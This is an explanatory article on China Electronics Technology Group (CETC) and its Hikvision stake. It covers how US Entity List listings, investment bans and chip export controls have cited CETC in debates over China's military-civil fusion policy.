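# CETC in US debates on military-civil fusion and AI export controls

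## What is CETC, and why does it come up in arguments about military-civil fusion?

China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) is a Chinese state-owned company that develops and makes electronics for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and for civilian customers. Its products include radar, military command systems, drones, computer chips and the machines that make them. It also controls many commercial businesses, including Hikvision, one of the world's largest makers of surveillance cameras.

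US officials and analysts often cite CETC in arguments about technology exports to China because it owns both radar laboratories and camera factories. They use it as an example of military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining its civilian and defence sectors so that technology, money and people move between them. Some go further and argue that the United States should restrict sales of advanced chips to China as a whole.

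### A company made out of laboratories

The Chinese government created CETC on 1 March 2002 from research institutes and companies under its Ministry of Information Industry. According to China Education and Research Network's *China Reshapes Research Institutes on Electronics* (2002), the group began with 46 institutes, 26 companies they controlled and 53,000 staff. Some experts hoped at the time that the merger would push institutes with little experience of competition into the open market. CETC's military role was never secret, and SASAC's *China Electronics Technology Group Corporation* (2016), a profile from the government body that oversees central state firms, lists it as one of ten military industry groups under direct central control.

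CETC's research institutes are older than the company, which was formed in 2002. Luce (2012) explained in *A Model Company* that many date from the defence build-up of the late 1950s and 1960s, and that they supplied electronics for China's first nuclear bomb, guided missile and satellite. Most continued their earlier research under CETC. The 54th Research Institute worked heavily on military and aerospace sensors and on communications, while the 45th appeared to develop consumer electronics almost exclusively. Luce could not clearly classify most of the others as military or commercial, because they worked on basic technologies and components that both kinds of manufacturer need.

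By 2012 CETC had 55 institutes, 184 commercial subsidiaries and 80,000 employees, according to Luce. Individual institutes had set up most of the subsidiaries to commercialise their research, and the group's products ranged from lasers and radar arrays to washing machines and power plants. The 54th institute won a contract to supply antennas for an Australian radio telescope. Through a subsidiary, the institute also had a joint venture with Harris Corporation, a US defence contractor, to make communications equipment. Luce nonetheless judged that most of CETC's products and services went to state and military customers, which included civilian government offices as well as the army.

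Outsiders find the group hard to follow. Its institutes often trade under other names (the 29th has called itself Siwi Electronics Corporation), and some subsidiaries do not mention their parent institutes on their websites. Luce thought this helped CETC escape notice abroad. A foreign supplier can deal with part of CETC without knowing it.

Recent revenue figures for the whole group are patchy. China Daily's *China Electronic Technology Group Corporation (CETC)* (2019) gives revenue of 204 billion yuan for 2017, about $32 billion. In 2021 CETC absorbed Potevio, a state-owned telecommunications firm, and annual revenue passed $50 billion. Grevatt, in *China's CETC absorbs defence IT rival*, described the merger as partly a way to make CETC more resilient to US sanctions. Craft's *China Electronics Technology Group* puts 2023 revenue at 395.8 billion yuan, but this latest figure deserves less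 trust because it comes from a commercial data vendor.

### Hikvision

A good part of that money comes from cameras. Hikvision was founded in Hangzhou in November 2001, three months before CETC, and listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange in 2010. Hikvision's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) shows that its largest shareholder is CETHIK Group, a CETC holding company, with 37.28 per cent. CETC Investment Holdings has another 2.71 per cent, and CETC's 52nd Research Institute has 1.97 per cent. The three act together, which gives CETC about 42 per cent of the company. The next largest shareholder, the investor Gong Hongjia, has 10.5 per cent. Hikvision names CETC as its "actual controller", the Chinese term for whoever ultimately directs a listed firm, and identifies 19 other listed companies that CETC also controls.

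Hikvision's revenue was 92.5 billion yuan in 2025. In 2023 it was 89.3 billion, more than a fifth of Craft's figure for all of CETC that year. If CETC counts Hikvision's sales in full, as a controlling owner normally would, CETC's total revenue is a poor measure of how much defence work it does. Hikvision also sells hundreds of products that run on large AI models, so it has an ordinary commercial reason to want advanced chips.

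CETC's stake in the camera maker Hikvision gives the defence group a share of the profits and a decisive say in who runs the company. Hikvision's board proposed a 2025 dividend of 7.50 yuan per ten shares, which would bring the three CETC shareholders about 2.9 billion yuan in total. The shareholder table doesn't show whether Hikvision's technology ends up in military equipment, or whether a chip that Hikvision buys could end up in a radar laboratory. Anyone who claims either needs evidence of the transfer itself, such as a joint project, a contract or a shipment. The 52nd institute's shareholding is only a reason to look for such evidence.

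### Two policies with similar names

In *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration*, a short paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Audrey Fritz defines military-civil fusion as a strategy for making China an economic, technological and military superpower by fusing its military and civilian industry and science. The policy replaced an older one that English speakers usually call civil-military integration. In Chinese, the two names differ by one word, with *jiehe* (combination) replaced by *ronghe* (fusion). Stone (2021) reports in *Military-Civil Fusion Terminology*, a guide for the US Air Force's China research institute, that Chinese strategists compare combination to bolting parts together and fusion to a chemical reaction.

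The practical difference is the direction in which resources were meant to move. Deng Xiaoping's policy moved factories and engineers out of military work to help a poor country grow. In 1978 he told the defence industries to devote at least half of their capacity to civilian goods. They built 475 production lines for this purpose during the 1980s, and firms with defence origins became well known for motorcycles, cars and televisions. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *A Revolutionary Evolution*, civilian goods rose from 8 per cent of state defence firms' output in 1978 to 70 per cent in 1998.

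Fusion is broader and gives much more weight to the opposite flow. Hu Jintao, then China's leader, introduced the phrase as a guiding principle in 2007. Xi Jinping announced in March 2015 that it would become a national strategy, and the Politburo ratified the decision a year later, according to NDU Press (2019). *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) explains that the aim is to let the PLA draw on the whole civilian economy. One way to do this is to open military procurement to companies from outside the old defence sector, so that the incumbents face some competition.

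The policies were less distinct than this suggests. One of Deng's slogans called for the civilian sector to support the military one, and in practice defence firms were to use their civilian sales to pay for military research. In 1963 the general in charge of China's electronics industry was already urging it to find military potential in civilian capabilities. Stone also points out that such slogans rarely have official definitions, so people can argue about whether a given company fits one.

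Much of what makes CETC look like a product of fusion is older than the policy. CETC was founded five years before Hu's speech. Its institutes founded most of their commercial subsidiaries in the two decades before 2012, and a military laboratory that sells consumer goods such as washing machines is doing roughly what Deng asked for. Hikvision's dividends fit Deng's slogan about civilian support for the military at least as well as they fit anything Xi has said. When Luce profiled the group in 2012, he described a policy of civil-military integration.

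There is evidence on the other side too. CETC was open about its goal of using civilian electronics to benefit the PLA, which is the kind of transfer that worries Washington. In June 2017 it flew what was then the world's largest swarm of fixed-wing drones, using a commercial model from a company in Wuhan. Luce found the 15th institute advertising itself on recruitment websites as the representative of Huawei and of Emerson Electric, an American manufacturer, to the PLA. He suggested that if even a few CETC units played this role, any company doing business with CETC would be tacitly helping the PLA to modernise. Job advertisements from one institute out of 55 are weak support for such a broad conclusion. They suggest that the 15th institute acted as a go-between, but they are little help in judging a firm that sold parts to a different CETC subsidiary.

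CETC is also an odd example of the claim that made military-civil fusion famous in the United States, which is that Chinese companies of every kind must by law share their technology with the military. Mike Pence, then vice-president, made this claim in 2019, and Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, repeated it in 2020. CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) recounts how officials in the first Trump administration used the policy to justify a broad range of measures. The claim is alarming because it covers private firms that don't want to work for the PLA. CETC is a state-owned defence contractor and doesn't need to be compelled, so its behaviour is weak evidence about what happens at an independent Chinese software company.

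### A phrase that Beijing stopped using

Fritz counts four uses of the phrase "military-civil fusion" in China's Five-Year Plan for 2011–15 and ten in the next one. The phrase does not appear in the plan for 2021–25. Liza Tobin, who worked on China at the US National Security Council from 2019 to 2021, attributes its absence to American pressure. "We made it radioactive," she told The Wire China for *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024). The outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which Beijing issued in March 2026, also omits the phrase.

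Martinson (2026), in *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, argues that Beijing hid the policy rather than ending it. His best evidence is that the strategy is still in the Communist Party's charter and that at least some of the provincial commissions the party set up to carry it out were still at work in 2025. He also infers from one line in a Guangdong appendix that an unpublished national fusion plan almost certainly exists, but this claim has weaker support. Still, a government that had dropped the policy would have little reason to keep staffing those commissions.

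McFaul and colleagues say the reasons for the silence are unclear, but they think Beijing's goals for the defence sector have not changed. Xi has also used other terms for much the same idea. In March 2023 he spoke to military officials about integrating the civilian and security sectors, and Cheung (2023), in *National Strategic Integration and Building of China's Strategic Power*, links the speech to what Xi calls an "integrated national strategic system". Searching recent Chinese documents only for "military-civil fusion" will therefore miss a good deal of relevant material.

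### How the United States restricts exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It can restrict a buyer or a product.

BIS restricts a buyer by adding it to the Entity List. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows BIS to list foreign organisations that the government judges a threat to US national security or foreign policy. If BIS lists a CETC radar institute, for example, an American company needs a licence to sell the institute an ordinary laboratory oscilloscope, even though it could sell the same instrument to an unlisted Chinese factory without one. BIS reviews many of these licence applications under a presumption of denial, which means it normally refuses them.

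The effect of listing part of a group like CETC depends on whether the listing also covers the companies it owns. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that extended listings to the affiliates of listed organisations. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026), like other press coverage, calls it the 50% Affiliates Rule, after the ownership share that triggers it. BIS suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027. For now, listing one institute does not automatically cover the companies it owns. Even if the rule were in force, CETC's 42 per cent stake in Hikvision would be below the threshold, so Hikvision would still need its own listing. It has had one since October 2019, when BIS listed it over surveillance in Xinjiang.

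A country-wide control, by contrast, attaches a licence requirement to a product for every buyer in a country. The main example is advanced AI chips, for which a hospital in Shanghai needs a US licence just as a radar institute does. In November 2026 BIS extended this approach to computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that data centres now need a licence for advanced chips if they use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. BIS (2026) presented the change as bringing remote access into line with its existing controls on physical shipments.

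Under the foreign direct product rule, either kind of US control can also cover certain goods that foreign companies make with US technology or software. A chip made in Taiwan may therefore need a US licence before it can go to China.

An official defending a listing has to make a case about one organisation, and CETC's military work is directly relevant to that. A country-wide control on chips also applies to the hospital, so its defenders have to make a case about the chips or the Chinese market in general. They might argue, for instance, that US officials could not tell whether the hospital's chips had ended up in the radar institute.

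## On what grounds has the US government restricted CETC?

Since 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has put at least 16 CETC research institutes and more than 30 companies and other bodies in the group on the Entity List. Its stated reasons have included illicit purchasing and involvement with island bases in the South China Sea, AI chips, spy balloons and quantum technology.

According to BIS's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2014), a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides which organisations are on the list. It needs a majority to add an organisation and a unanimous vote to remove one. The officials must have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the organisation is acting against US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. In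 CETC's case, BIS has usually published a sentence or two of conclusions without the facts behind them, so outsiders can seldom verify its reasons, though they can judge whether a reason is plausible for a given institute.

### Illicit procurement and the risk of diversion

The 2014 rule added CETC's 29th institute, in Chengdu, for illicitly procuring goods and technology for unauthorised military use in China. BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities; and Modification of Entry on the Entity List* (2018) added 44 entities, 27 of which were CETC's 13th, 14th, 38th and 55th institutes and 23 bodies beneath them.

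BIS accused the 13th and 55th institutes, along with 14 of the subordinate bodies, of the same illicit procurement. For the 14th and 38th institutes and the other nine bodies, it found only an "unacceptable risk" that American goods would end up in military use. That risk was predictable, because both institutes are radar laboratories in a defence group and do military work routinely, with no need to divert goods in secret.

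The subordinate bodies are a harder case. BIS accused one of them, Hebei Medicines Health, of illicit procurement in the same sentence as the 13th institute, a semiconductor laboratory. The charge covers "all of these entities", which implies evidence against each, but BIS gave no details about any of them. If the laboratory bought American parts through a health company, that would be a real example of a civilian front serving a military buyer. Even then, the parts would have come from abroad rather than from an independent Chinese firm.

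### Islands and military modernisation

In August 2020 BIS listed 24 Chinese companies for helping the PLA to build and arm artificial islands in the South China Sea. They included CETC's 7th and 30th institutes, two firms under the 7th, and several dredging companies. BIS did not specify what the institutes had supplied or allege that they had misused anything American.

BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021) listed the 52nd institute, which owns a small stake in Hikvision, and Hangzhou Hikmicro Sensing Technology, a Hikvision subsidiary, for "their support of China's military modernization". In the same rule, BIS accused several other companies of acquiring American goods for the PLA, but it did not accuse these two of doing so. The Hikmicro listing is closer to what people usually mean by military-civil fusion than most of the 2018 additions, because BIS accused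 a company in a commercial camera group of supporting the armed forces, though it cited no product or contract as evidence.

In August 2022, BIS added CETC's 43rd and 58th institutes and five other organisations to the Entity List, again for acquiring or trying to acquire American goods in support of the PLA's modernisation. This time officials themselves brought up military-civil fusion. In BIS's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Entities to Entity List* (2022), Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of the bureau, said that the Chinese programme required BIS "to be vigilant and act forcefully when necessary". The seven organisations were not very good examples of military-civil fusion, since six were institutes of state space or defence groups. An export to the 58th institute reaches a defence group without passing through a civilian company.

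### The AI chip rule of December 2022

Four months later, BIS's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022) added the listing that ties CETC most closely to AI. It grouped 21 organisations and gave the same reason for listing all of them. Ten were companies of Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips. Seven were the 28th institute and companies that carry its name, CETC's name or the LES brand. The other four included a computing institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a laboratory at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology.

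BIS found that all 21 entities had acquired or tried to acquire American goods in support of China's military modernisation. It called them "major artificial intelligence (AI) chip research and development, manufacturing and sales entities" and said they were, or had close ties to, government organisations that support the military and the defence industry.

The description of a major AI chip business fits Cambricon but doesn't obviously fit the 28th. BIS lists Nanjing Institute of Electronic Engineering as one of the institute's other names, which identifies it as the Nanjing laboratory known for military command systems. That laboratory might well want AI chips, but it has no reputation for designing or selling them. The names of the related companies, such as Nanjing LES Information Technology, don't suggest a chip business either. The remark about military ties is plainly true of the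 28th. Whether it is true of Cambricon depends on what BIS meant by "close ties", which it didn't explain.

BIS may have seen the 21 entities as a supply chain, in which Cambricon designs chips, the academy's institute does research and the 28th builds the results into command systems. If so, its description could be accurate for the group as a whole without fitting every member. But BIS published no evidence of a purchase, project or shipment connecting Cambricon to the 28th, and naming both in the same paragraph does not establish a connection.

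The grouping mattered because BIS placed only these 21 of the rule's additions under the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain foreign-made goods. BIS did not apply the foreign direct product rule to Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, which makes chip-manufacturing machines, although it also accused that company of acquiring American goods for military modernisation. The foreign direct product rule can be the most damaging part of a listing for a chip designer, which needs another company's factory, but for a command-systems laboratory it mainly closes a way around the ban on buying American chips.

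The 28th is still a reasonable target for listing because it is a military command laboratory, however BIS describes it. But the poor fit of that description matters when people cite the rule as official proof that CETC is a major AI chip maker, or that a commercial chip designer supplies CETC.

In the same rule, BIS made a much more concrete charge against the 13th institute. It found that the institute and one of its subsidiaries had supplied Russian parties before the full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and continued to contract with them afterwards. BIS classed both as Russian "military end users" and moved them to an outright policy of denial, with case-by-case review only for food and medicine.

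In the rule, BIS listed Yangtze Memory Technologies, a memory chip maker, because it saw a risk that the company would pass goods to listed firms such as Huawei and Hikvision. Restricting a company over where its goods might go next is a step from restricting one buyer towards restricting the wider Chinese market.

### Balloons and quantum technology

On 4 February 2023 the US military shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. Six days later BIS added CETC's 48th institute and five companies to the Entity List. BIS's *Additions to the Entity List* (2023) gives the reason as their support for the PLA's aerospace programmes, including airships, balloons and their components. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that CETC as a whole makes blimps. The 48th institute works on solar components and power systems, which a high-altitude balloon could use. BIS did not specify what the institute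 had supplied or claim that any of it was on the downed balloon.

In May 2024 BIS added 37 more Chinese organisations to the Entity List, 22 of them over quantum technology (BIS, 2024). The rule's text on FR Tracker lists CETC's 16th, 32nd and 36th institutes and a subsidiary, CETC Chip Technology. BIS accused the 22 quantum-related organisations of seeking American goods to advance China's quantum capabilities, and said the technology has military applications (Federal Register, 2024).

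CETC Chip Technology is a Chongqing business in analogue circuits, micro-acoustic devices and optoelectronics, according to Sun (2024) in the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost. It isn't a quantum company in the ordinary sense. The charge is plausible because quantum laboratories could use such components, but many other customers could use them too.

BIS's reasoning was also looser than in 2018, because it relied on American goods helping a field of science with military uses rather than on a military customer. This is close to an argument for controlling the technology regardless of who buys it. CETC's status as a defence group adds little to such an argument, and BIS applied the same reasoning to the University of Science and Technology of China.

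The 45th institute was a more surprising addition, because Luce thought in 2012 that it developed consumer electronics almost exclusively. BIS included it among the organisations that had shipped controlled goods to Russia (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The institute may have changed in those 12 years, or the goods may have been ordinary electronics with military uses. Either way, it would be risky to rely on a fixed division between CETC's civilian and military institutes.

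### Investment bans and the Pentagon's list

BIS has restricted individual parts of CETC, while the Treasury and the Pentagon have both named the parent company. In November 2020, President Trump barred Americans from trading the public securities of companies the Pentagon had identified as Chinese military companies. President Biden reissued the ban in June 2021 and extended it to surveillance technology. *Sweeping U.S. Lists Seek to Restrict Trade and Investment*, a guide from the Wisconsin Project, which monitors weapons proliferation, shows both the CETC parent and Hikvision on the resulting Treasury list.

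A company qualifies for that list if it works in China's defence or surveillance sector, or if it owns or belongs to a company that does. The US government doesn't have to prove misconduct, and CETC clearly qualifies. Because the Chinese state owns CETC, the investment ban probably matters more for its subsidiary Hikvision, whose shares trade in Shenzhen.

The Pentagon also publishes an annual list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States, known as the 1260H list after the section of law that requires it. The list originally carried no restrictions, but Congress later barred the Pentagon from contracting with companies on it. The June 2026 edition, published in the Federal Register as *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies*, names CETC and its 14th, 15th and 32nd institutes.

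The Pentagon calls CETC a "military-civil fusion contributor" because of its affiliations with the PLA, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the agency that regulates China's defence industry. The Pentagon doesn't cite any technology that moved from a civilian firm to a military one.

The contributor label is also a poor guide to who does military work. Alibaba and Baidu have it because of affiliations with the same ministry, and the carmaker BYD has it partly for that reason. China National Nuclear Corporation, which has worked on China's nuclear weapons, does not have it, and neither do three other companies on the list with CETC in their names. Hikvision qualifies through the government's "Single Champion" designation, although the Pentagon separately asserts that the company is directly affiliated with the PLA. Because the legal category is so broad, the label is weak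 evidence that CETC transfers civilian technology.

The Pentagon's list and the Entity List can also differ. In June 2026 the Pentagon removed Anhui Sun Create Electronics from its list without giving a reason in its notice. BIS had added the company to the Entity List in 2018 as a subordinate of the 38th institute, and the Pentagon's decision doesn't undo that listing.

### Should BIS list the whole group?

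According to the Wisconsin Project's guide, the Entity List in about 2021 included CETC's subsidiaries but not CETC itself, although it included some other state-owned groups directly, including China General Nuclear Power and the oil company CNOOC. BIS has since added more of CETC's institutes, one or a few at a time.

The first argument for treating CETC as a single organisation is that its institutes could evade restrictions that list them individually. The institutes use several names, some share addresses with their companies, and a listed institute could ask an unlisted sister institute to place an order for it. BIS explained in 2018 that it gave no advance notice of listings partly because targets might use the time to set up aliases or change addresses. Its entries that year also included apparent misspellings, such as "Hebei Bowel Technology" for a company called Bowei. A single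 entry for the whole group would save exporters some of the work of checking whether a buyer is covered.

The legal test makes a group-wide listing difficult. BIS could probably find enough facts about the parent, which runs a defence group, but an illicit purchase by the 13th institute is not evidence against a washing-machine business elsewhere in CETC. Supporters of a group-wide listing can reply that a common owner can move goods and money between the two. That suspicion is reasonable, but BIS has not published it as a reason for these listings.

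Listing the parent company would also achieve fairly little while BIS keeps its 50 per cent affiliates rule suspended (now until January 2027). A licence requirement applies when a listed organisation is the buyer, an intermediary or the end user. An entry for the parent alone would therefore restrict sales to headquarters, but not orders that an unlisted CETC factory places for its own use.

If the rule returned, any company at least half owned by a listed institute would be restricted without needing its own entry. That would include some of the firms that CETC's institutes founded to commercialise their research. If CETC itself were also listed, the rule would cover every company in which it held at least half. BIS has put off considering public comments on the rule until a future rulemaking, so its final form is also unsettled.

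The rule's return now depends partly on Beijing, since DIGITIMES links the latest extension to the trade truce between the two countries. On 9 November 2026 China's commerce ministry announced two-month extensions to two of its own suspensions. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) covers the suspended ban on sending those entities dual-use goods. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) covers the suspended ban on 11 organisations trading with China or making new investments there. The ministry attributed both decisions to the latest round of trade talks, which Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) places in New York and Washington that September.

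Beijing imposed both measures in April 2025, months before BIS issued the affiliates rule, but the measures and the rule are now part of the same truce. Washington's willingness to suspend the rule under that truce, first for a year and then for another two months, makes it harder to argue that every majority-owned subsidiary of a listed CETC institute is an urgent military risk. The institutes' own listings remain in force.

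## How have Congress, its commissions and policy analysts argued from CETC?

Congress established the "military-civil fusion contributor" label that the Pentagon gives CETC in the defence law that took effect on 1 January 2021, which also created the 1260H list. The law sets out eight ways for a company to qualify. A company can qualify through the kinds of affiliation that the Pentagon cites for CETC, or by operating in one of the enterprise zones that China set up for fusion, holding a licence to make military goods, or advertising on a military procurement website. The eighth test lets the Pentagon add any other company it thinks appropriate.

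These tests vary a lot in how much they reveal. A firm with a military production licence has probably sold something to the PLA or hopes to, whereas a firm in a fusion zone may just have wanted cheap premises. CETC would meet several of the tests because the state set it up as a military industry group. A member of Congress who calls CETC a fusion contributor is therefore legally correct, regardless of how much the label reveals about the company.

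### Chinese products in American buildings

Congress's best-known action against a CETC business was its August 2018 ban on federal agencies buying Hikvision's video equipment for purposes such as guarding government buildings. Representative Vicky Hartzler, a Missouri Republican, had sponsored the measure in the House amid concern that Beijing could use the cameras to spy on Americans.

The same law put the same restriction on Dahua, Hikvision's main Chinese rival. CETC controls Hikvision, while Dahua's controlling shareholder was its founder, Fu Liquan. Congress restricted both companies, so it seems to have cared less about CETC's ownership than about what the products did and which government could put pressure on their makers. Those concerns are a reasonable basis for a purchasing ban, but they have little to do with exports.

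Congress has recently made much the same argument about AI models. In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that American companies were coming to depend on Chinese models whose weights, the numerical settings needed to run or modify them, are openly available. The foreword compares these models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked. An annex covers the AI developer Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force.

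Zhipu is a more useful case than CETC for judging whether civilian AI reaches the military, because it started as a commercial spin-off from a university. Evidence that Zhipu worked with the PLA would point to a transfer across the civilian-military boundary that fusion is supposed to remove, while evidence that two CETC institutes worked together would not.

### Hidden partners and unseen licences

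The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to advise it, warned in a 2019 chapter on emerging technologies that military-civil fusion was so broad and opaque that ordinary research partnerships and business deals could end up helping the Chinese military.

CETC's many trading names support that warning fairly well, since an American university or manufacturer could easily work with part of the group by mistake. The most direct conclusion is that Americans need better information about their partners. In 2019 the commission proposed an advisory board under the FBI, where universities and federal agencies would discuss how to protect sensitive research. A ban on chip sales to every Chinese company would need a further argument.

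By 2023 the commission went further and told Congress that export controls were hard to enforce because military-civil fusion lets technology flow seamlessly between China's commercial sector and its military, according to Roll Call's *China commission calls for stronger tech export controls* (2023). The commission also thought existing limits on American investment in Chinese technology were too weak.

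If the flow were seamless, restricting individual buyers would be nearly pointless, since any unrestricted company could pass its purchases on. This is the most direct argument from fusion to country-wide controls. CETC offers only limited support for it, though, because a transfer between its subsidiaries and its institutes stays inside one state-owned group. To show that the flow is seamless across the economy, the commission would need many cases of unrelated companies passing technology to the PLA, and some idea of how often companies refused or were never asked.

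The commission's more recent proposals have dealt partly with how Washington runs its export controls. In 2024 it asked Congress to give BIS more money for analysis and enforcement, as Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported, and to require BIS to tell the relevant committees about licences it grants for sales to Entity List organisations. This would matter for CETC because a presumption of denial still allows some approvals, and without the licence records Congress cannot tell how strictly BIS applies it to the group's listed institutes. In August 2025 Congress passed a law requiring annual reports on applications for such licences.

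USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) went further and proposed merging several export control and sanctions offices, including BIS and the Treasury's sanctions office, into a single body, citing China's persistent evasion of American controls. A merger might fix inconsistencies such as the treatment of CETC, which the Treasury restricts as a whole and BIS restricts in parts. A single office would have to choose one approach, though the merger itself wouldn't settle which is right.

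USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working group paper, argues that China gains an advantage by using AI throughout its factories and collecting the resulting data. Openly available models reduce the computing power a factory needs, so this advantage depends less and less on the most advanced chips. Even successful controls on the computing power used to train models might not stop it. Hikvision, the part of CETC with the most obvious commercial use for AI, sells cameras and sensors for industrial use and is well placed to benefit. Chip controls may therefore affect it only modestly.

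AI and chips remain near the top of the commission's agenda. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) was published on 18 November. One chapter covers China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from silicon wafers to finished models, and another covers how China turns data into economic and military assets. The report makes 30 recommendations, including ten that the commission treats as priorities, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026).

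### What the military takes, and what it might take

The Pentagon also reports to Congress every year on China's armed forces. Its December 2025 report, covered by DefenseScoop (2025), describes large language models as useful to the PLA for writing code in cyber operations, answering commanders' questions and tailoring propaganda. The Pentagon asserts that the PLA uses military-civil fusion to "ensure" that China's academic and commercial AI researchers give military projects "robust, continuous support".

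The next sentence makes a more cautious claim, that fusion gives the PLA "an opportunity" to put recent private-sector breakthroughs into military systems. An opportunity is much easier to establish than continuous support, and it may be enough to justify some policies. An official deciding whether to let a new chip into China might reasonably worry about what the PLA could do with it next year. But showing that commercial AI companies already work for the PLA requires records of that work.

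Some members of Congress have asked for controls based on what a buyer does. In an August 2026 letter released by Senator Wyden's office, they urged the administration to finish rules on exports and help from Americans that support military intelligence in China and other countries of concern. They wanted BIS to use powers Congress gave it in 2022 and to extend the controls to governments that spy on the United States or repeatedly abuse human rights.

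A rule of this kind could cover an unlisted CETC institute that builds equipment for Chinese military intelligence, without BIS having to find and list it first. An ordinary hospital in Shanghai could still buy. But an exporter has to know, or at least have reason to suspect, what the buyer is doing, and CETC's many trading names make that difficult.

### The drone swarm of June 2017

The best example of CETC using civilian technology is the drone swarm it flew in June 2017. The drones were small commercial fixed-wing aircraft from a company in Wuhan, of the sort that hobbyists and surveyors buy. CETC launched 119 of them from catapults and had them gather in the air and fly in formation. Its previous record was 67.

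The civilian company supplied the airframes. CETC was showing off the system that made the 119 aircraft a swarm by letting them share information, keep their distance from each other and change formation. The test therefore shows that a defence group could build a military research project around a cheap civilian product. It also suggests why the PLA would want access to the commercial market, since a laboratory that can buy its aircraft off the shelf can afford to lose some in testing.

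The test doesn't show that anyone forced the Wuhan company to help. A firm that sells drones to the public may not know or care that one customer is a defence laboratory, and CETC could have bought the aircraft without any national fusion strategy. The test also doesn't show whether the PLA ever adopted the system, or whether the swarm would have held together while an enemy jammed its radio links.

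American practice was similar. In October 2016 the Pentagon released 103 small Perdix drones from three fighter jets over California. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had produced the original design. Few people would conclude from the students' role that American universities must work for the military.

US law can nonetheless treat a commercial drone maker as part of China's defence industry without proof of compulsion. In September 2025 Paul Friedman, a federal district judge in Washington, upheld the Pentagon's decision to list DJI, the world's largest maker of consumer drones, as a Chinese military company. Friedman relied partly on the military usefulness of DJI's products and considered the company's policies against military use irrelevant. The Wuhan company might also qualify by that standard, whatever its view of CETC's project.

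Some people cite CETC's 2017 swarm as a reason to control advanced chips. The comparison partly holds, since listing CETC would do little to keep it from getting hobby aircraft that any Chinese shop could sell it, and the same would be true of a chip on open sale in China. But large AI chips are expensive, come from very few suppliers and usually sit in data centres, so officials have a better chance of tracking them than of tracking hobby aircraft. There is also no sign that the swarm needed a restricted American chip, so a ban on advanced AI chips would probably not have stopped it.

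### How much fusion is enough?

Elsa Kania, an analyst of Chinese military technology, has been one of the main critics of how Washington talks about fusion. She took the policy seriously from early on, and testified to the USCC in February 2017 about Chinese unmanned systems and military AI. *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*, her 2019 article in *The Strategy Bridge*, described China's effort as serious and noted both its similarities to American practice and its differences.

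Kania and Lorand Laskai developed the criticism in the 2021 CNAS report on the myths of military-civil fusion. They objected that American officials often described an unfinished strategy as though it were already working, and treated every Chinese company as a willing or conscripted supplier. Beijing would hardly need a national campaign to integrate the military and civilian sectors if they were already integrated. A private company that wants military work has to get security clearances and compete with state groups such as CETC that have known the customers for decades. Some companies would rather protect their foreign sales than seek military work.

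The usual evidence that China can compel companies to help the state is its 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. The law is a good reason to worry about data held by a Chinese camera company. It is weaker evidence that an AI company must spend two years developing targeting software for the PLA, which would take engineers, money and some willingness to do the job well. Even so, a Chinese company has far less protection from government pressure than an American one, and refusing can be risky even without a specific legal order.

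Emily Weinstein, then an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), replied in *Foreign Policy* to the CNAS report, arguing that Americans shouldn't underestimate military-civil fusion. The strategy could be wasteful and incomplete and still give the PLA technology it would otherwise lack.

Weinstein's point is strong for chips, because the military may need only a small share of the market. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese companies bought a million advanced chips a year and the PLA needed 5,000, or half of one per cent. Even if Kania and Laskai are right that most companies never work with the PLA, the few that do could supply every chip it wanted.

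However, the controls are also harder to defend if the PLA needs only 5,000 chips, because smugglers might supply that many, or the PLA might manage with older or Chinese chips. A country-wide control could shut American companies out of most of a large market and still not stop the military from getting enough chips. It would be much more likely to slow China's AI industry as a whole, which needs far more of them. Anyone who supports the controls for that reason has to argue for slowing the whole industry, and that argument is about equally strong whether or not military-civil fusion works.

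Little of this affects the narrower case for restricting CETC itself, which rests on the group's own military work.

### The AI commission's targeted controls

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018, barely relied on military-civil fusion in its case for technology controls. It published its final report in March 2021. *Technology Protection*, the commission's summary of the relevant chapter, doesn't mention CETC and mentions fusion only in a footnote about a 2020 order that suspended visas for some Chinese students and researchers.

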